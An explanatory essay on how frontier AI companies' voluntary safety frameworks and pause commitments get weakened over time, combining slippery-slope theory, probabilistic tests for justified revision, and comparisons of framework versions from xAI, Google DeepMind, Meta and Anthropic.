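# How AI safety commitments are weakened step by step

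## What safety commitments are, and how one weakening can lead to the next

AI safety commitments are promises made by the companies that develop the most capable AI models, or duties that lawmakers place on those companies, to keep dangerous capabilities under control. The most detailed promises are in safety frameworks, which are published policies that describe which AI capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

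Companies sometimes tighten the promises in these documents and sometimes loosen them, often a little at a time. This raises the question of whether each loosening makes the next one more likely. Lawyers, economists and political theorists studied this question, which they call the slippery slope, before it came up for AI, and most of the ideas needed to judge the AI cases come from them.

### If a model can do X, we will do Y

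The idea of a safety framework dates from 2023, and the first company tried one out that September, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. When METR updated the survey in December 2025, twelve companies had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Anthropic's was then at version 2.2, OpenAI's at version 2 and Google DeepMind's at version 3.0.

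The core of most frameworks is a promise to apply stronger safeguards if a model reaches a described level of ability, called a capability threshold. In version 2 of OpenAI's framework, a model crosses the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what publicly available tools offered in 2021. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model crosses the higher "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. OpenAI then promises to have safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model.

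A promise like that depends on several others. Someone has to describe how the harm could happen, design tests for the ability, run them thoroughly enough to reveal what the model can do, repeat them as the model improves, and delay the release if the safeguards aren't ready. Some companies have promised only some of these steps. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve included a procedure for changing the framework.

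A company can loosen its commitments in many ways. It can raise a threshold or word it more vaguely, test less often, accept weaker safeguards, or drop its pause commitment, the promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. People outside the field would probably notice only the last of these.

These commitments are voluntary unless a law refers to them. One such law, California's Senate Bill 53, requires a large developer of frontier models (the most capable ones) to write, publish and comply with a framework. The developer still chooses its own thresholds and only has to describe how it defines and assesses them. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act is slightly more specific about a framework's contents. Companies that sign it agree to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

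### Slope or common pressure

Suppose a company relaxes its testing schedule in spring (decision A) and drops its pause commitment in autumn (decision B). If A helped bring about B, this may be a slippery slope. The broadest definition of the term comes from *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the American law professor Eugene Volokh. A slippery slope exists whenever decision A, which someone might like, ends up "materially increasing the probability that others will bring about decision B", which that person opposes. A need not logically imply B, B need not be a larger step of the same kind, and the move from A to B can be slow or sudden.

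Put as a comparison, B is likelier if A happens than if A does not:

P(B if A) > P(B if not A)

The size of the gap matters as much as its existence. Volokh breaks the decision about A into how much one likes A, how much one dislikes B, and how likely A is to lead others to B. A supporter of A should compare the benefit of A with the harm of B multiplied by the gap, which is how much A raises the chance of B. Suppose the relaxed schedule has a benefit of 2 on some scale, losing the pause commitment would do 50 units of harm, and relaxing the schedule raises the chance of losing the commitment from 10% to 20%. The added expected harm is then 5, which outweighs the benefit. If the chance rose only to 12%, the added expected harm would be 1, and relaxing the schedule would be worthwhile.

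A series of weakenings does not by itself show a slope. Competition or a shortage of money can push a company to make concession A and later concession B, when it would have made B even without A. Under this kind of common pressure, an outside force causes several weakenings without any one of them causing the next. This leaves the same pattern in the record as a slope does. In a hypothetical industry, half the companies are under heavy competitive pressure and half are under light pressure. A company under heavy pressure makes A with probability 0.8 and, independently, B with probability 0.8. For a company under light pressure, both probabilities are 0.2. Among companies that make A, 68% also make B, compared with 32% of those that refuse A. Yet A has no effect on B. If a law stopped every company from making A, half of them would still make B, the same share as before.

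The comparison in the definition therefore has to be between two versions of the same company, at the same moment and under equal pressure, one that makes the first concession and one that someone prevents from making it. No one can observe both versions.

If each weakening makes the next one easier, defending the first small commitment also protects the later ones, so a dispute over a testing schedule can matter far more than the schedule itself. If a common pressure such as competition causes each weakening separately, winning that dispute saves only the schedule, and the effort would do more good against the pressure itself, for instance through a law that binds all the rivals at once. The two can also combine, when competition pushes a company to weaken its commitments and an earlier concession has made it more likely to give in.

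History rarely proves that one step helped cause the next. Gun confiscation followed gun registration in England, New York City and Australia. Volokh thinks registration probably made confiscation easier, but grants that nobody can be sure it was one of the causes. The article uses hypothetical examples for the same reason, as Volokh feared that real case studies might be "more controversial than persuasive".

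In *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope*, the political theorist Andrew Lister (2006) accepts that an earlier decision A and a later decision B may share a deeper cause, but thinks the written record can help show whether A led to B. A slippery slope is more plausible when the people who decide B cite A as one of their reasons. In 1965 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on married couples using contraceptives, and three justices denied that the ruling had any wider implications. In 1972 the Court relied on that ruling to extend the right to unmarried couples, and it later cited the same ruling as its starting point when it struck down laws against gay sex. Such citations are not proof, because someone who wanted B anyway will cite any available precedent.

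### Compromises that come apart

Volokh found many processes behind slippery slopes, although the image of a slope suggests only one. Several of them work even if nobody involved is careless or changes their mind.

In a cost-lowering slope, the first decision makes the second one cheaper. *Slippery Slope June*, Volokh's serialised version of the article, gives the example of a city considering street cameras. In a hypothetical electorate, 20% want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. Of those who want either kind of camera, 30% think cameras are too expensive. A proposal for cameras with face recognition therefore gets 42% and fails, while a proposal for plain cameras gets 56% and passes. A few years later the cameras are already up, so their expense is no longer an objection, and face recognition passes with 60%. The voters who wanted only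 plain cameras end up with face recognition anyway, unless the city bought cameras that cannot run the software. Similarly, once an AI company has built a version of its model without biology filters to give to vetted researchers, it can offer that version to other customers at almost no extra cost.

Rules that people ignore create an enforcement need. Volokh's example is a ban on marijuana. Some voters would rather have no ban, but once there is one they would rather see it harshly enforced than widely flouted. In the invented figures, a harsh ban gets only 50% when marijuana is legal, short of the 55% that a change requires. A mild ban gets 60%, and after that harsh enforcement also gets 60%. The slide here runs towards strictness, and in AI it could too: legislators who voted against a reporting duty may vote for fines once companies start to ignore it. Inside a company the same impatience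 can point the other way. Staff who would never have proposed abolishing a testing deadline may prefer abolition to a deadline that the company keeps missing. (If they simply get used to the misses, because nothing bad follows, the term is normalisation of deviance.)

One step can also lead to the next through demands for equal treatment. Even people who never wanted school vouchers object when parents can use them at private secular schools but not at religious ones. They reason that if the state is going to pay for private schools, it should pay for all of them. Volokh also gives the real case of Dutch courts, which first declined to punish doctors who helped terminally ill patients to die. The courts then extended this to patients with unbearable suffering who were not dying, and later to people whose suffering was mental, including a 50-year-old woman grieving for her two sons. The argument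 each time was that the new patients suffered as the earlier ones had. In AI, a regulator that exempts one developer from a safety test can expect others to ask for the same exemption. A company's safety framework can provide for such a request in advance through a competitor clause, which allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival has a similar model with weaker ones.

These slopes all involve a group of people who like both extremes better than the compromise between them. Their preferences are called multi-peaked because a graph of how much such a person likes each option, ordered from strict to lax, has a peak at either end and a dip in the middle.

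A hypothetical vote on an AI company's pause rule shows how far this can move a group. The options are a strict rule (S), a rule with an escape clause (E) and no rule (N).

| Group | Share | First choice | Second choice | Last choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromisers | 35% | E | S | N | They want a rule, with some give in it |
| Opponents | 33% | N | E | S | They want as little rule as possible |
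| Purists | 32% | S | N | E | They think a rule with a loophole misleads |

At the start, the strict rule is in force. Someone proposes adding the escape clause, and it passes by 68 to 32 with the votes of the compromisers and the opponents. A year later, someone proposes scrapping the weakened rule. The opponents vote for this because they never wanted a rule, and the purists join them because they would rather have no rule than one that reassures people without protecting them. The proposal passes by 65 to 35. A proposal to scrap the strict rule at the start would have lost by 67 to 33.

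The compromisers fare worst. They voted to replace the strict rule, their second choice, with their first choice, and the second vote left them with their last. If they had foreseen that vote and sided with the purists in the first, the strict rule would have survived by 67 to 33.

The slide depends on the purists' odd preference for no rule over the escape clause. If they had preferred the clause, it would have beaten abolition by 67 to 33 and the slide would have stopped there. Only a little over half of the purists need to hold this preference, because the opponents bring 33 points to the second vote and abolition needs 18 more to win.

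In principle the company could reinstate the strict rule, which still beats no rule by 67 to 33, and successive majorities could keep cycling through the same options. But the economists Rizzo and Whitman point out in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that reversing a policy is often expensive, which makes it harder to go back up a slippery slope than to slide down it. By the time of a third vote, the company may have trained the model that the strict rule would have stopped, and signed customers for it. If supporters who make up 18 of the 67 points now think reinstatement is too expensive and vote against it, it fails 49 to 51. Lister attributes the difficulty of reversal to the larger majority that most political systems need for any change. That would not explain this case, where reinstatement has more votes than the second weakening had. Another of Lister's remarks might explain it: people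 who opposed a change can still think it wrong to undo it once others have come to rely on it.

Rizzo and Whitman invented a starker example. A proposal for more generous welfare passes with 51% support, and a proposal for tighter immigration rules to go with it then passes with support from a different 51%. Yet 98% of the population preferred the original situation to the two changes together.

The model describes decisions made by vote, so it fits a legislature or a board with factions better than a company whose chief executive decides alone. This kind of slope also occurs only if some people rank the options as the purists do, and whether they do has to be checked in each case.

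### Changed minds, inattention and power

In all those examples people's opinions stay the same, but on an attitude-altering slope the first decision changes what people think is normal or right. Volokh explains this by what he calls the is-ought heuristic, in which people take what the law allows (is) as evidence of what is acceptable (ought). For example, someone who knows nothing about peyote can reasonably guess from Congress's ban that it is dangerous.

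People can extend the guess too far, though. In 1979 the US Supreme Court let the police collect the telephone numbers a person dialled without first getting a warrant. When Congress debated similar tracking of internet use after the attacks of September 2001, members mostly argued about whether web addresses resemble phone numbers, and few people asked whether the telephone ruling had been right. The debate also left out one of the Court's reasons, that callers know the phone company keeps such records for its own business. In AI, a respected laboratory might release a model before its safety tests are complete, for reasons specific to that model, and employees elsewhere might conclude that responsible laboratories do this.

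Volokh expects such slopes mostly when people have no strong views of their own, trust the institution that took the first step, and think the question calls for experts. Where to set the threshold for a dangerous AI capability looks like that kind of question for nearly everyone.

A first step also changes what seems extreme. In an experiment Volokh reports, half the people choosing between a cheap camera and a mid-range one took the mid-range one. When the experimenters added an expensive camera, 72% did. After a company has halved its testing, a further cut may look moderate compared with ending testing altogether.

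People also tend to conclude that a first concession was harmless if nothing bad follows it, but that is very weak evidence when disasters are rare. Suppose a looser safeguard raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 3%. The chance of a year without one falls only from 99% to 97%, so an observer learns almost nothing from such a year about whether the change was safe.

Small-change tolerance is the tendency to let steps pass because each seems too small to contest. It requires only inattention. Volokh imagines a ban on .50-calibre rifles, which few people own. Most voters will not look into it, reporters would rather cover something new than the seventh step in a series, and anyone who fights the ban hard risks looking like a crank. The decision then falls to whoever cares most, or to the institutions people usually defer to. Similarly, an AI company that softens two sentences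 in each new version of its framework can expect less scrutiny than one that makes all the changes at once. The company is generally the party that cares most about a voluntary framework, and it also drafts the changes and describes them to the public.

In a political power slope, one decision changes who has a say in the next. In another of Volokh's invented electorates, half the people own guns. 80% of owners oppose a handgun ban and 75% of non-owners favour it, so the ban fails with 52.5% against. The legislature then makes buying a gun slow and costly, and over the years the share of owners falls to 40%. Opposition to the ban drops to 47%, even though opinion within each group hasn't changed. In AI, this would most obviously happen through money, because a company that wins permission to sell a powerful model can spend some of the revenue on lobbying against the next restriction.

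Political momentum depends on apparent power, because legislators do not know how strong a lobby really is and judge it by its latest result. When the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, Representative Charles Schumer announced that the gun lobby's "stranglehold" on Congress was broken, and supporters looked forward to more victories. Likewise, a legislator who has just seen AI companies defeat a safety bill may decide that sponsoring another would waste a year.

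### Slopes that run through vague words

A commitment can also weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. Rizzo and Whitman describe a slippery slope that comes from vague wording in a rule. It resembles the old puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand from a heap always leaves a heap, so by repetition a single grain must be a heap. For example, all possible cases might lie on a scale from 0, the clearest case against some action, to 1, the clearest case for it. Officials consider cases less than 0.1 apart similar and treat them alike. They act in a case at 0.95. A case at 0.90 is similar, so they act there too, then at 0.85, and so on down to 0.10, where acting is plainly a mistake. Each comparison was reasonable, but the chain of comparisons led to an error because two cases can each resemble a third without resembling one another.

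Safety frameworks contain many words that allow this. In version 2.2 of its framework, which it has since replaced, Anthropic asked whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's threshold depends on whether the assistance is "meaningful". Suppose a company decides that one model would not help significantly. The next model is only slightly better, so the same verdict seems fair. A dozen models later, the company may be releasing a model without extra safeguards, even though it would have placed that model over the threshold if it had judged it without reference to earlier ones. This can happen without any change to the framework's wording. The drift can also go towards caution, if the first model the company judges is clearly dangerous and it compares later ones with that.

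Numerical thresholds only partly solve the problem of vagueness. METR found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, whereas Microsoft prefers descriptions in words because they are more flexible. A score sets a precise threshold, but Rizzo and Whitman warn that people can then argue over where to set it. For example, if a law allows the execution of murderers with an IQ of 70, someone will ask why a murderer with an IQ of 69 should be treated differently. They also describe "empirical vagueness", where a concept is precise in theory but nobody has the information to apply it. A threshold based on novices' ability to make a pathogen with a model's help has this problem if the company can only test the model on written questions.

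Lister doubts that simple vagueness does much harm. A jury of six is hardly different from a jury of five, but everyone can see that the line has to go somewhere, and it holds. Lister considers words like "hateful" dangerous because people disagree about the values involved, which more precise measurement can't resolve. "Significantly help" seems to have some of both problems. A trial with volunteers can measure how much a model adds to what novices manage without it. But deciding how much is too much requires a judgement about acceptable risk, and a launch date may well affect a team's judgement.

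Concern for reputation can produce a similar chain. Rizzo and Whitman imagine judges who want to make merciful exceptions to a rule but do not want to look like renegades. Only the most merciful judge is willing to make the first exception. Each exception makes the next look less unusual, so judges who are less inclined to mercy begin making them too, and the courts end up more lenient than most of the judges think right. On this model, the first AI company to release a system without the safeguards it had promised would face the most embarrassment, and later companies that did the same might attract little criticism.

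### Why not simply refuse the second step?

The standard objection to slope arguments is that they lead people to reject a sound decision today "for fear of having to draw a sound distinction tomorrow", a line Volokh attributes to the English jurist Frederick Maitland. On this view, the company should judge the testing schedule on its merits, and if dropping the pause commitment would be wrong, it can refuse when somebody proposes that. Critics also say that slope arguments would rule out too much, since almost any institution could be a first step towards something terrible. Volokh partly agrees, noting that police departments can lead to a police state, but that societies accept the risk because they need police.

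Volokh's reply is that "There's a different 'we' involved". The people who support A may continue to see a good line between A and B, but the outcome depends on where the other decision-makers draw the line after A. In the vote on the pause rule, the compromisers could still tell an escape clause from abolition, but they were outvoted. At an AI company, the others might be a new chief executive or a new board. They might also be the same people two years later, with investors to satisfy. Volokh sets that case aside, but Rizzo and Whitman's chain of similar cases covers it, since one person alone can move from each case to the next. Rizzo and Whitman add that the first decision often changes the advantages and disadvantages of the second. The later decision-makers can still refuse, but they have more to lose by refusing.

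This answers the charge that slope arguments are a fallacy, but it does not justify opposing every change. Volokh describes a "slippery slope inefficiency", in which a good measure fails because enough of its natural supporters fear what might come after it. A firm barrier against a later step can therefore make the first step easier to accept. Lister worries about this more than Volokh does, because people often see slopes where there are none, and because someone who opposes a measure only over its supporters' further plans turns an occasional partner into a permanent enemy. Lister would therefore allow slope arguments only under strict conditions. An employee who opposed the relaxed testing schedule on these grounds would have to name the mechanism by which it could lead to the loss of the pause commitment. The employee would also have to show that this loss was bad enough, and that the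 new schedule made it enough more likely, to clearly outweigh the schedule's benefits, and have reason to think that only refusing the schedule could remove the danger.

Volokh notes that blocking A can itself lead to B, if people lose patience with what they see as obstinacy. For example, a company that cannot drop a test that no longer measures anything useful may eventually abandon the framework that contains it. In that case, the probability of B without A is well above zero, and could even be higher than the probability of B with A.

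Sometimes people who opposed B are right to support it after trying A, because the milder step showed them that their fears were mistaken. Volokh notes that some people call this "learning" and others call it "desensitization". He says an opponent of B should welcome such a slope only if they have some reason to doubt their own view of B and are fairly confident that whatever persuades others will persuade them too. When an AI company relaxes one safeguard, waits a year and then relaxes another, whether that is learning or desensitization depends on what the company could have observed during the year if the first relaxation had been a mistake.

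## How to tell a justified revision from erosion

Companies write safety frameworks expecting to change them. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), for example, opens with a plan to "continuously review and adjust" the document. The first companies to write frameworks had to set thresholds for abilities that no model yet had, and choose tests that nobody had tried on such a model. Some of their guesses were probably too strict and others too lax. A company that never loosened a rule would be stuck with some of its early mistakes.

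Erosion is a weakening that no new evidence about risk or feasibility justifies, so a loosened commitment is not enough to prove it. Suppose a company starts testing its models every six months instead of every three. The edit to its framework would be the same whether it had found that quarterly tests never caught anything half-yearly tests would have missed, or only needed the testers for a product launch. The change may well be justified in the first case, but in the second it is erosion.

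### Five tests

For example, a company's framework might require a six-week trial with novice volunteers for any model that scores above 70% on a written virology exam. A new model scores 74%, and the company replaces the trial with a one-week review by experts. Five questions help to judge a change like this.

1. New fact: does the company name a specific new fact about the risk, or about what is feasible?
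2. Timing: would that fact have justified the change before any model came near the threshold?
3. Symmetry: would equally strong evidence in the other direction have tightened the rule?
4. Exchange: did the company add other safeguards in return?
5. Notice: did the company announce the change, and did outsiders check it, before it took effect?

A justified revision responds to a fact the company did not know when it wrote the rule. Suppose the rule requires a trial with volunteers before the launch of any model that scores high on a test of dangerous capabilities, and the company now wants to drop the trial. A finding that volunteers who used three earlier high-scoring models did no better than volunteers with a search engine would be a new fact, because someone could check it and it could have come out differently. A statement such as "Our understanding has matured" does not meet that standard.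 Nor does the fact that the trial would delay the launch, because the company already knew that trials take time when it wrote the rule.

If the company would have dropped the trial on the same finding when its best model scored 40%, the launch is not the reason for dropping it. A late change can be justified, since much of the evidence about a threshold can't exist until a model gets close to it. It looks worse if the company had the evidence for years and found the rule unreasonable only when the rule was about to constrain it.

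The symmetry test is whether the company would have tightened its rule if the volunteers had done alarmingly well with a model that scored 60%. The best evidence that it would have is a note, written before the trial, of which result would lead it to do so. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) retells a complaint made in 1631 by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches. Spee wrote that accusers took a prisoner's fear as proof of guilt, but also took a lack of fear as proof, on the grounds that witches pretend to be innocent. A company reasons in the same way if it relaxes its safeguards when a model does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, on the grounds that the model is harmless, and also when a model does well, on the grounds that the test is too crude.

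When a company replaces a safeguard, the new one has to cover the same risk. Filters that block virology questions might make up for a missing trial, but a stricter password policy would not. No replacement is needed if the evidence shows that the old rule protected nobody. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies reword their frameworks, describes a trade of this kind that Meta made in 2026. Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which requires strong evidence that the mitigations withstand attack and reduce the risk to moderate.

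Notice gives people a chance to object, and an outside check brings in someone who gains nothing from the launch. Both are much more useful before a change than after it, because afterwards the company may already have released the model. California's law requires only that a company publish its reasons within thirty days of a material change.

A change can fail one of these tests and still be justified, because the company may have good evidence it hasn't published. Outsiders can usually look up whether a company named a new fact, added a safeguard or gave notice. Timing and symmetry are harder to judge, because they depend on what the company would have done in circumstances that never arose. A long record of revisions might help outsiders judge symmetry, but using probability theory to interpret that record may be less simple than it first seems.

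### Why honest beliefs should not drift

Someone who learns from evidence cannot expect their opinion to move, on average, in a particular direction. Let H be the claim that a strict rule is necessary, and E a test result that may or may not turn up. A company's present credence in H, meaning the probability it gives to H, must equal the average of its two possible later credences, each weighted by its chance of coming about:

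P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Here P(H | E) is the credence in H after seeing E. The equation follows from the basic rules of probability and extends to any number of possible results. If managers expect next year's evidence to leave them less worried on average, they already have grounds to be less worried and should lower their credence today.

*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an analyst watches a series of trials that each end in success or failure. The analyst starts with equal credence in two theories, one that the chance of success is exactly one half and the other that it is some unknown number. After five successes in a row, credence in the second theory has risen from 50% to 84%. A sixth success, which now has a probability of 80%, would raise it to 90%, and a failure would lower it to 60%.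 The average of those two credences, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is the current 84%.

If a company's policy follows its beliefs, and those beliefs have no expected drift, one might think that its loosenings and tightenings should roughly balance. If each revision were an independent flip of a fair coin, eight loosenings in a row would have a probability of (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. Anyone who saw such a run would have good reason to suspect that something other than evidence caused it.

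### Why policy can drift anyway

But the equation fixes only the average of future beliefs, so the changes need not behave like coin flips, and the direction of the next one can be very predictable. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. Their confidence has a 99% chance of rising to 100% and a 1% chance of falling to zero. Similarly, a company that is 95% sure a safeguard is useless should expect most of its tests to be reassuring, and might honestly loosen the safeguard slightly many times in a row. It should also plan for the small chance that it will have to tighten the safeguard a great deal.

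Policy can drift even when beliefs are as likely to rise as to fall, because a rule usually changes only when belief crosses some threshold. Suppose a company has a credence of 0.6 that a strict rule is necessary, and will keep the rule as long as its credence stays above 0.5. Next year's evidence will move the credence to 0.8 or 0.4, with equal chance. The average is still 0.6, so the company's beliefs are unbiased. But its policy can only loosen, because at 0.4 it drops the rule, while at 0.8 it keeps the rule, which is already the strictest available. Among eight companies in this position, about four would drop the rule and none would tighten it, so someone who counted only the changes would see only loosening.

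How far this excuses a company depends on how sure it was at the start. Carlsmith points out that a credence should never have more than a 1 in x chance of growing x-fold. The company at 0.6 has a credence of 0.4 that the rule is unnecessary, which could honestly rise to 0.5 with a probability of up to 80%. For a company that started at 0.9, that credence is only 0.1 and would have to grow fivefold to reach 0.5, which has a probability of at most 20%. So if most companies that once called a rule essential later drop it, they were probably less sure than they sounded, or something besides evidence moved them, unless one surprising piece of news persuaded them all.

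The excuse also weakens with time. After the first loosening, the rule is no longer the strictest option, so policy can move both ways. A company at 0.4 still thinks there is a 40% chance that the rule was necessary, so if the truth eventually comes out, companies like it should want the rule back in 40% of cases. Honest learning can easily explain a batch of first loosenings, but it does not easily explain a long record in which dropped rules never return. Part of that record might exist because policies are hard to reverse, as Rizzo and Whitman emphasise. The excuse fits yes-or-no promises, such as a pause commitment, much better than testing schedules or numerical thresholds, which a company can usually move in either direction from the start.

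Another of Carlsmith's examples suggests that honest companies might often grow more cautious over time. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that such a waterfall would be deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. The person will most likely see no sign, and the risk will then rise to 10%, even though they still expect to survive. Carlsmith thinks some reasonable views about AI work the same way. People who expect very powerful AI and think it will probably turn out fine should expect to grow more worried as it approaches, and to relax only later. A company with such views would need a particular reason to loosen its rules just as its models neared the thresholds.

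### Two versions side by side

Counting the commitments a company has loosened is therefore of little use in judging whether the changes were justified, unless the reasons are also known. Outsiders can look for those reasons by comparing versions of the company's framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) does this for xAI and Google DeepMind, which both revised their frameworks during the study. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk.

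Their main aim was to grade the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four headings of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. On each criterion a framework could score between 0 and 100%, depending on how fully it covered a checklist. A statement that the company "may consider" a measure earned less than a firm promise. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency. Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that took the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54%. (SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.)

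The scores measure only whether a commitment is present, so a company could set a capability threshold too high to catch a dangerous model in time and lose no points. The study's comparison of old and new wording, excerpted below, is more useful for judging erosion. The xAI versions date from February and August 2025, and the DeepMind versions are 2.0 and 3.0. A red team is a group that tries to break a model's safeguards, and a safety case is a structured argument that a model is safe enough.

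| Company | Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside testing of safeguards | Promises tests by external red teams | "may also provide" red teams with unredacted documents |
| xAI | Warning law enforcement | Promises to do so immediately | "may notify" |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Progress accelerating "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | Progress accelerating "from historical rates" |
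| Google DeepMind | Safety cases | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Monitoring after release | Lists four sources of information | "post-market monitoring" |
| Google DeepMind | Oversight | Names three councils | "appropriate governance function" |

DeepMind's new version also allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose.

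xAI (2025) had called its February text a "draft framework", so readers had less reason to treat it as a promise. The timing still looks bad. The draft contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded them on tests of cyber ability, according to Stelling and colleagues. The August version left those thresholds out, and xAI published no explanation.

DeepMind may have had a good reason to delete "2x". It is hard to tell whether AI has doubled the pace of AI research without knowing how fast that research would have gone otherwise. But DeepMind gave no reason for the deletion. As Zhu notes, its announcement described the definitions of its capability levels as "sharpened".

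Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has adapted its commitments or weakened them unless it publishes change logs and explains its reasons. They cite Anthropic as evidence that companies can do better, because it explained at length why it dropped its pause commitment in 2026.

They also warn that a company's public text can differ from its internal practice. A company may strengthen its procedures while simplifying the document that describes them. It may also fail to do what it wrote. xAI promised to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests. DeepMind may well still consult all four of the sources it used to list, but if it stopped, nobody outside the company could point to a broken promise.

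### What companies leave out of their own accounts

Stelling and colleagues selected changes that had lowered scores, so their examples don't show how typical such changes were. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. A split that uneven would almost never happen if each change were an independent coin flip, but changes within one revision are not independent, because the same people make them at the same time for the same reasons. If each revision counts once, loosenings were the majority in nine of the twelve. Twelve coin flips would give at least nine heads about 7% of the time.

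The companies also added 173 new commitments. If every addition counts as a tightening, tightenings slightly outnumbered loosenings, about 250 to 230. That doesn't show that the two balance, because this count gives a new reporting procedure the same weight as a lost pause commitment. There is some evidence of symmetry in DeepMind's record. DeepMind weakened 17 commitments and strengthened 7 in the revision that Stelling and colleagues examined, then strengthened 10 and weakened 6 in the next one, version 3.1.

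Zhu then checked what the companies had disclosed. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. For the other eight, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction. For 64% of the 392 changes, they would not. In roughly half of these cases, the company had at least mentioned the topic. Microsoft, for example, used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It changed this to every twelve months and described the change in its log as "adjusting the update cadence".

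Readers would have missed 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. If vague mentions count as disclosure, the figures are 33% and 30%, so the companies were more often vague about a weakening than silent about it. Zhu does not infer a motive, because whoever writes a change log may simply describe what they set out to do. The percentages are somewhat uncertain because Claude, Anthropic's model, did the first round of classification, and the only human who checked it was Zhu, who had designed the categories. When two other Claude models reclassified a sample, they agreed closely with Zhu about which commitments had weakened, but much less about which changes the companies had announced. The overall rates changed by only a few points.

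Zhu also found nine cases where a company had replaced the file without changing its version number. Most of these edits fixed links, spelling or formatting. In March 2025, however, Meta kept the version number at 1.1 but deleted the words "match or" from the description of which models its framework covers. As a result, the framework no longer covered models that only equalled the most capable ones.

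## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It revised its framework three times before withdrawing the promise in February 2026. All the texts are public, so anyone can check how strong the promise was at each stage and what Anthropic said about the changes.

### A promise with an emergency exit

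Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic's models at the time needed only ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 if, for example, access to it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophic attack. Anthropic would then have to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. If it could not do so in time, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

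Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It meant the tests to give a warning some way before a model reached the real danger point. If a model triggered a warning and the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training while staff checked for a false alarm. If the alarm was real, training would not resume until the security measures were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause".

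Two passages dealt with rivals. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would consult governments before using this exception and make its case publicly as far as possible. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank IAPS, called this a "narrow case".

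The other passage, a footnote, was stricter. Under it, Anthropic would measure a model's risk compared with a world without other advanced AI, so that a rival's dangerous model could not make Anthropic's look acceptable. The stated purpose was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

### A wider exception

Anthropic replaced this policy with version 2.0 in October 2024. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the new version as more flexible "while maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The main text of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) supports this description. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would not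 train anything equally capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

But a footnote about how the policy could change contained a much wider exception than the old one. It applied if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed "a serious risk for the world". In that case Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would add little to the danger. If it did, it would also acknowledge how high the overall risk was and try hard to persuade the US government to regulate.

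The 2024 exception no longer required the rival to resemble a rogue state or catastrophe to be imminent. In 2023 Anthropic would have loosened its rules to help stop a reckless developer, but now it might loosen them because the risk it added would be small, which is close to the argument it had rejected a year earlier.

Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0 describes eleven notable changes but omits the wider exception. It also omits the end of the promise to manage finances for a pause, which Anthropic replaced with a promise only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses. Someone who relied on the changelog would have thought the pause commitment was intact.

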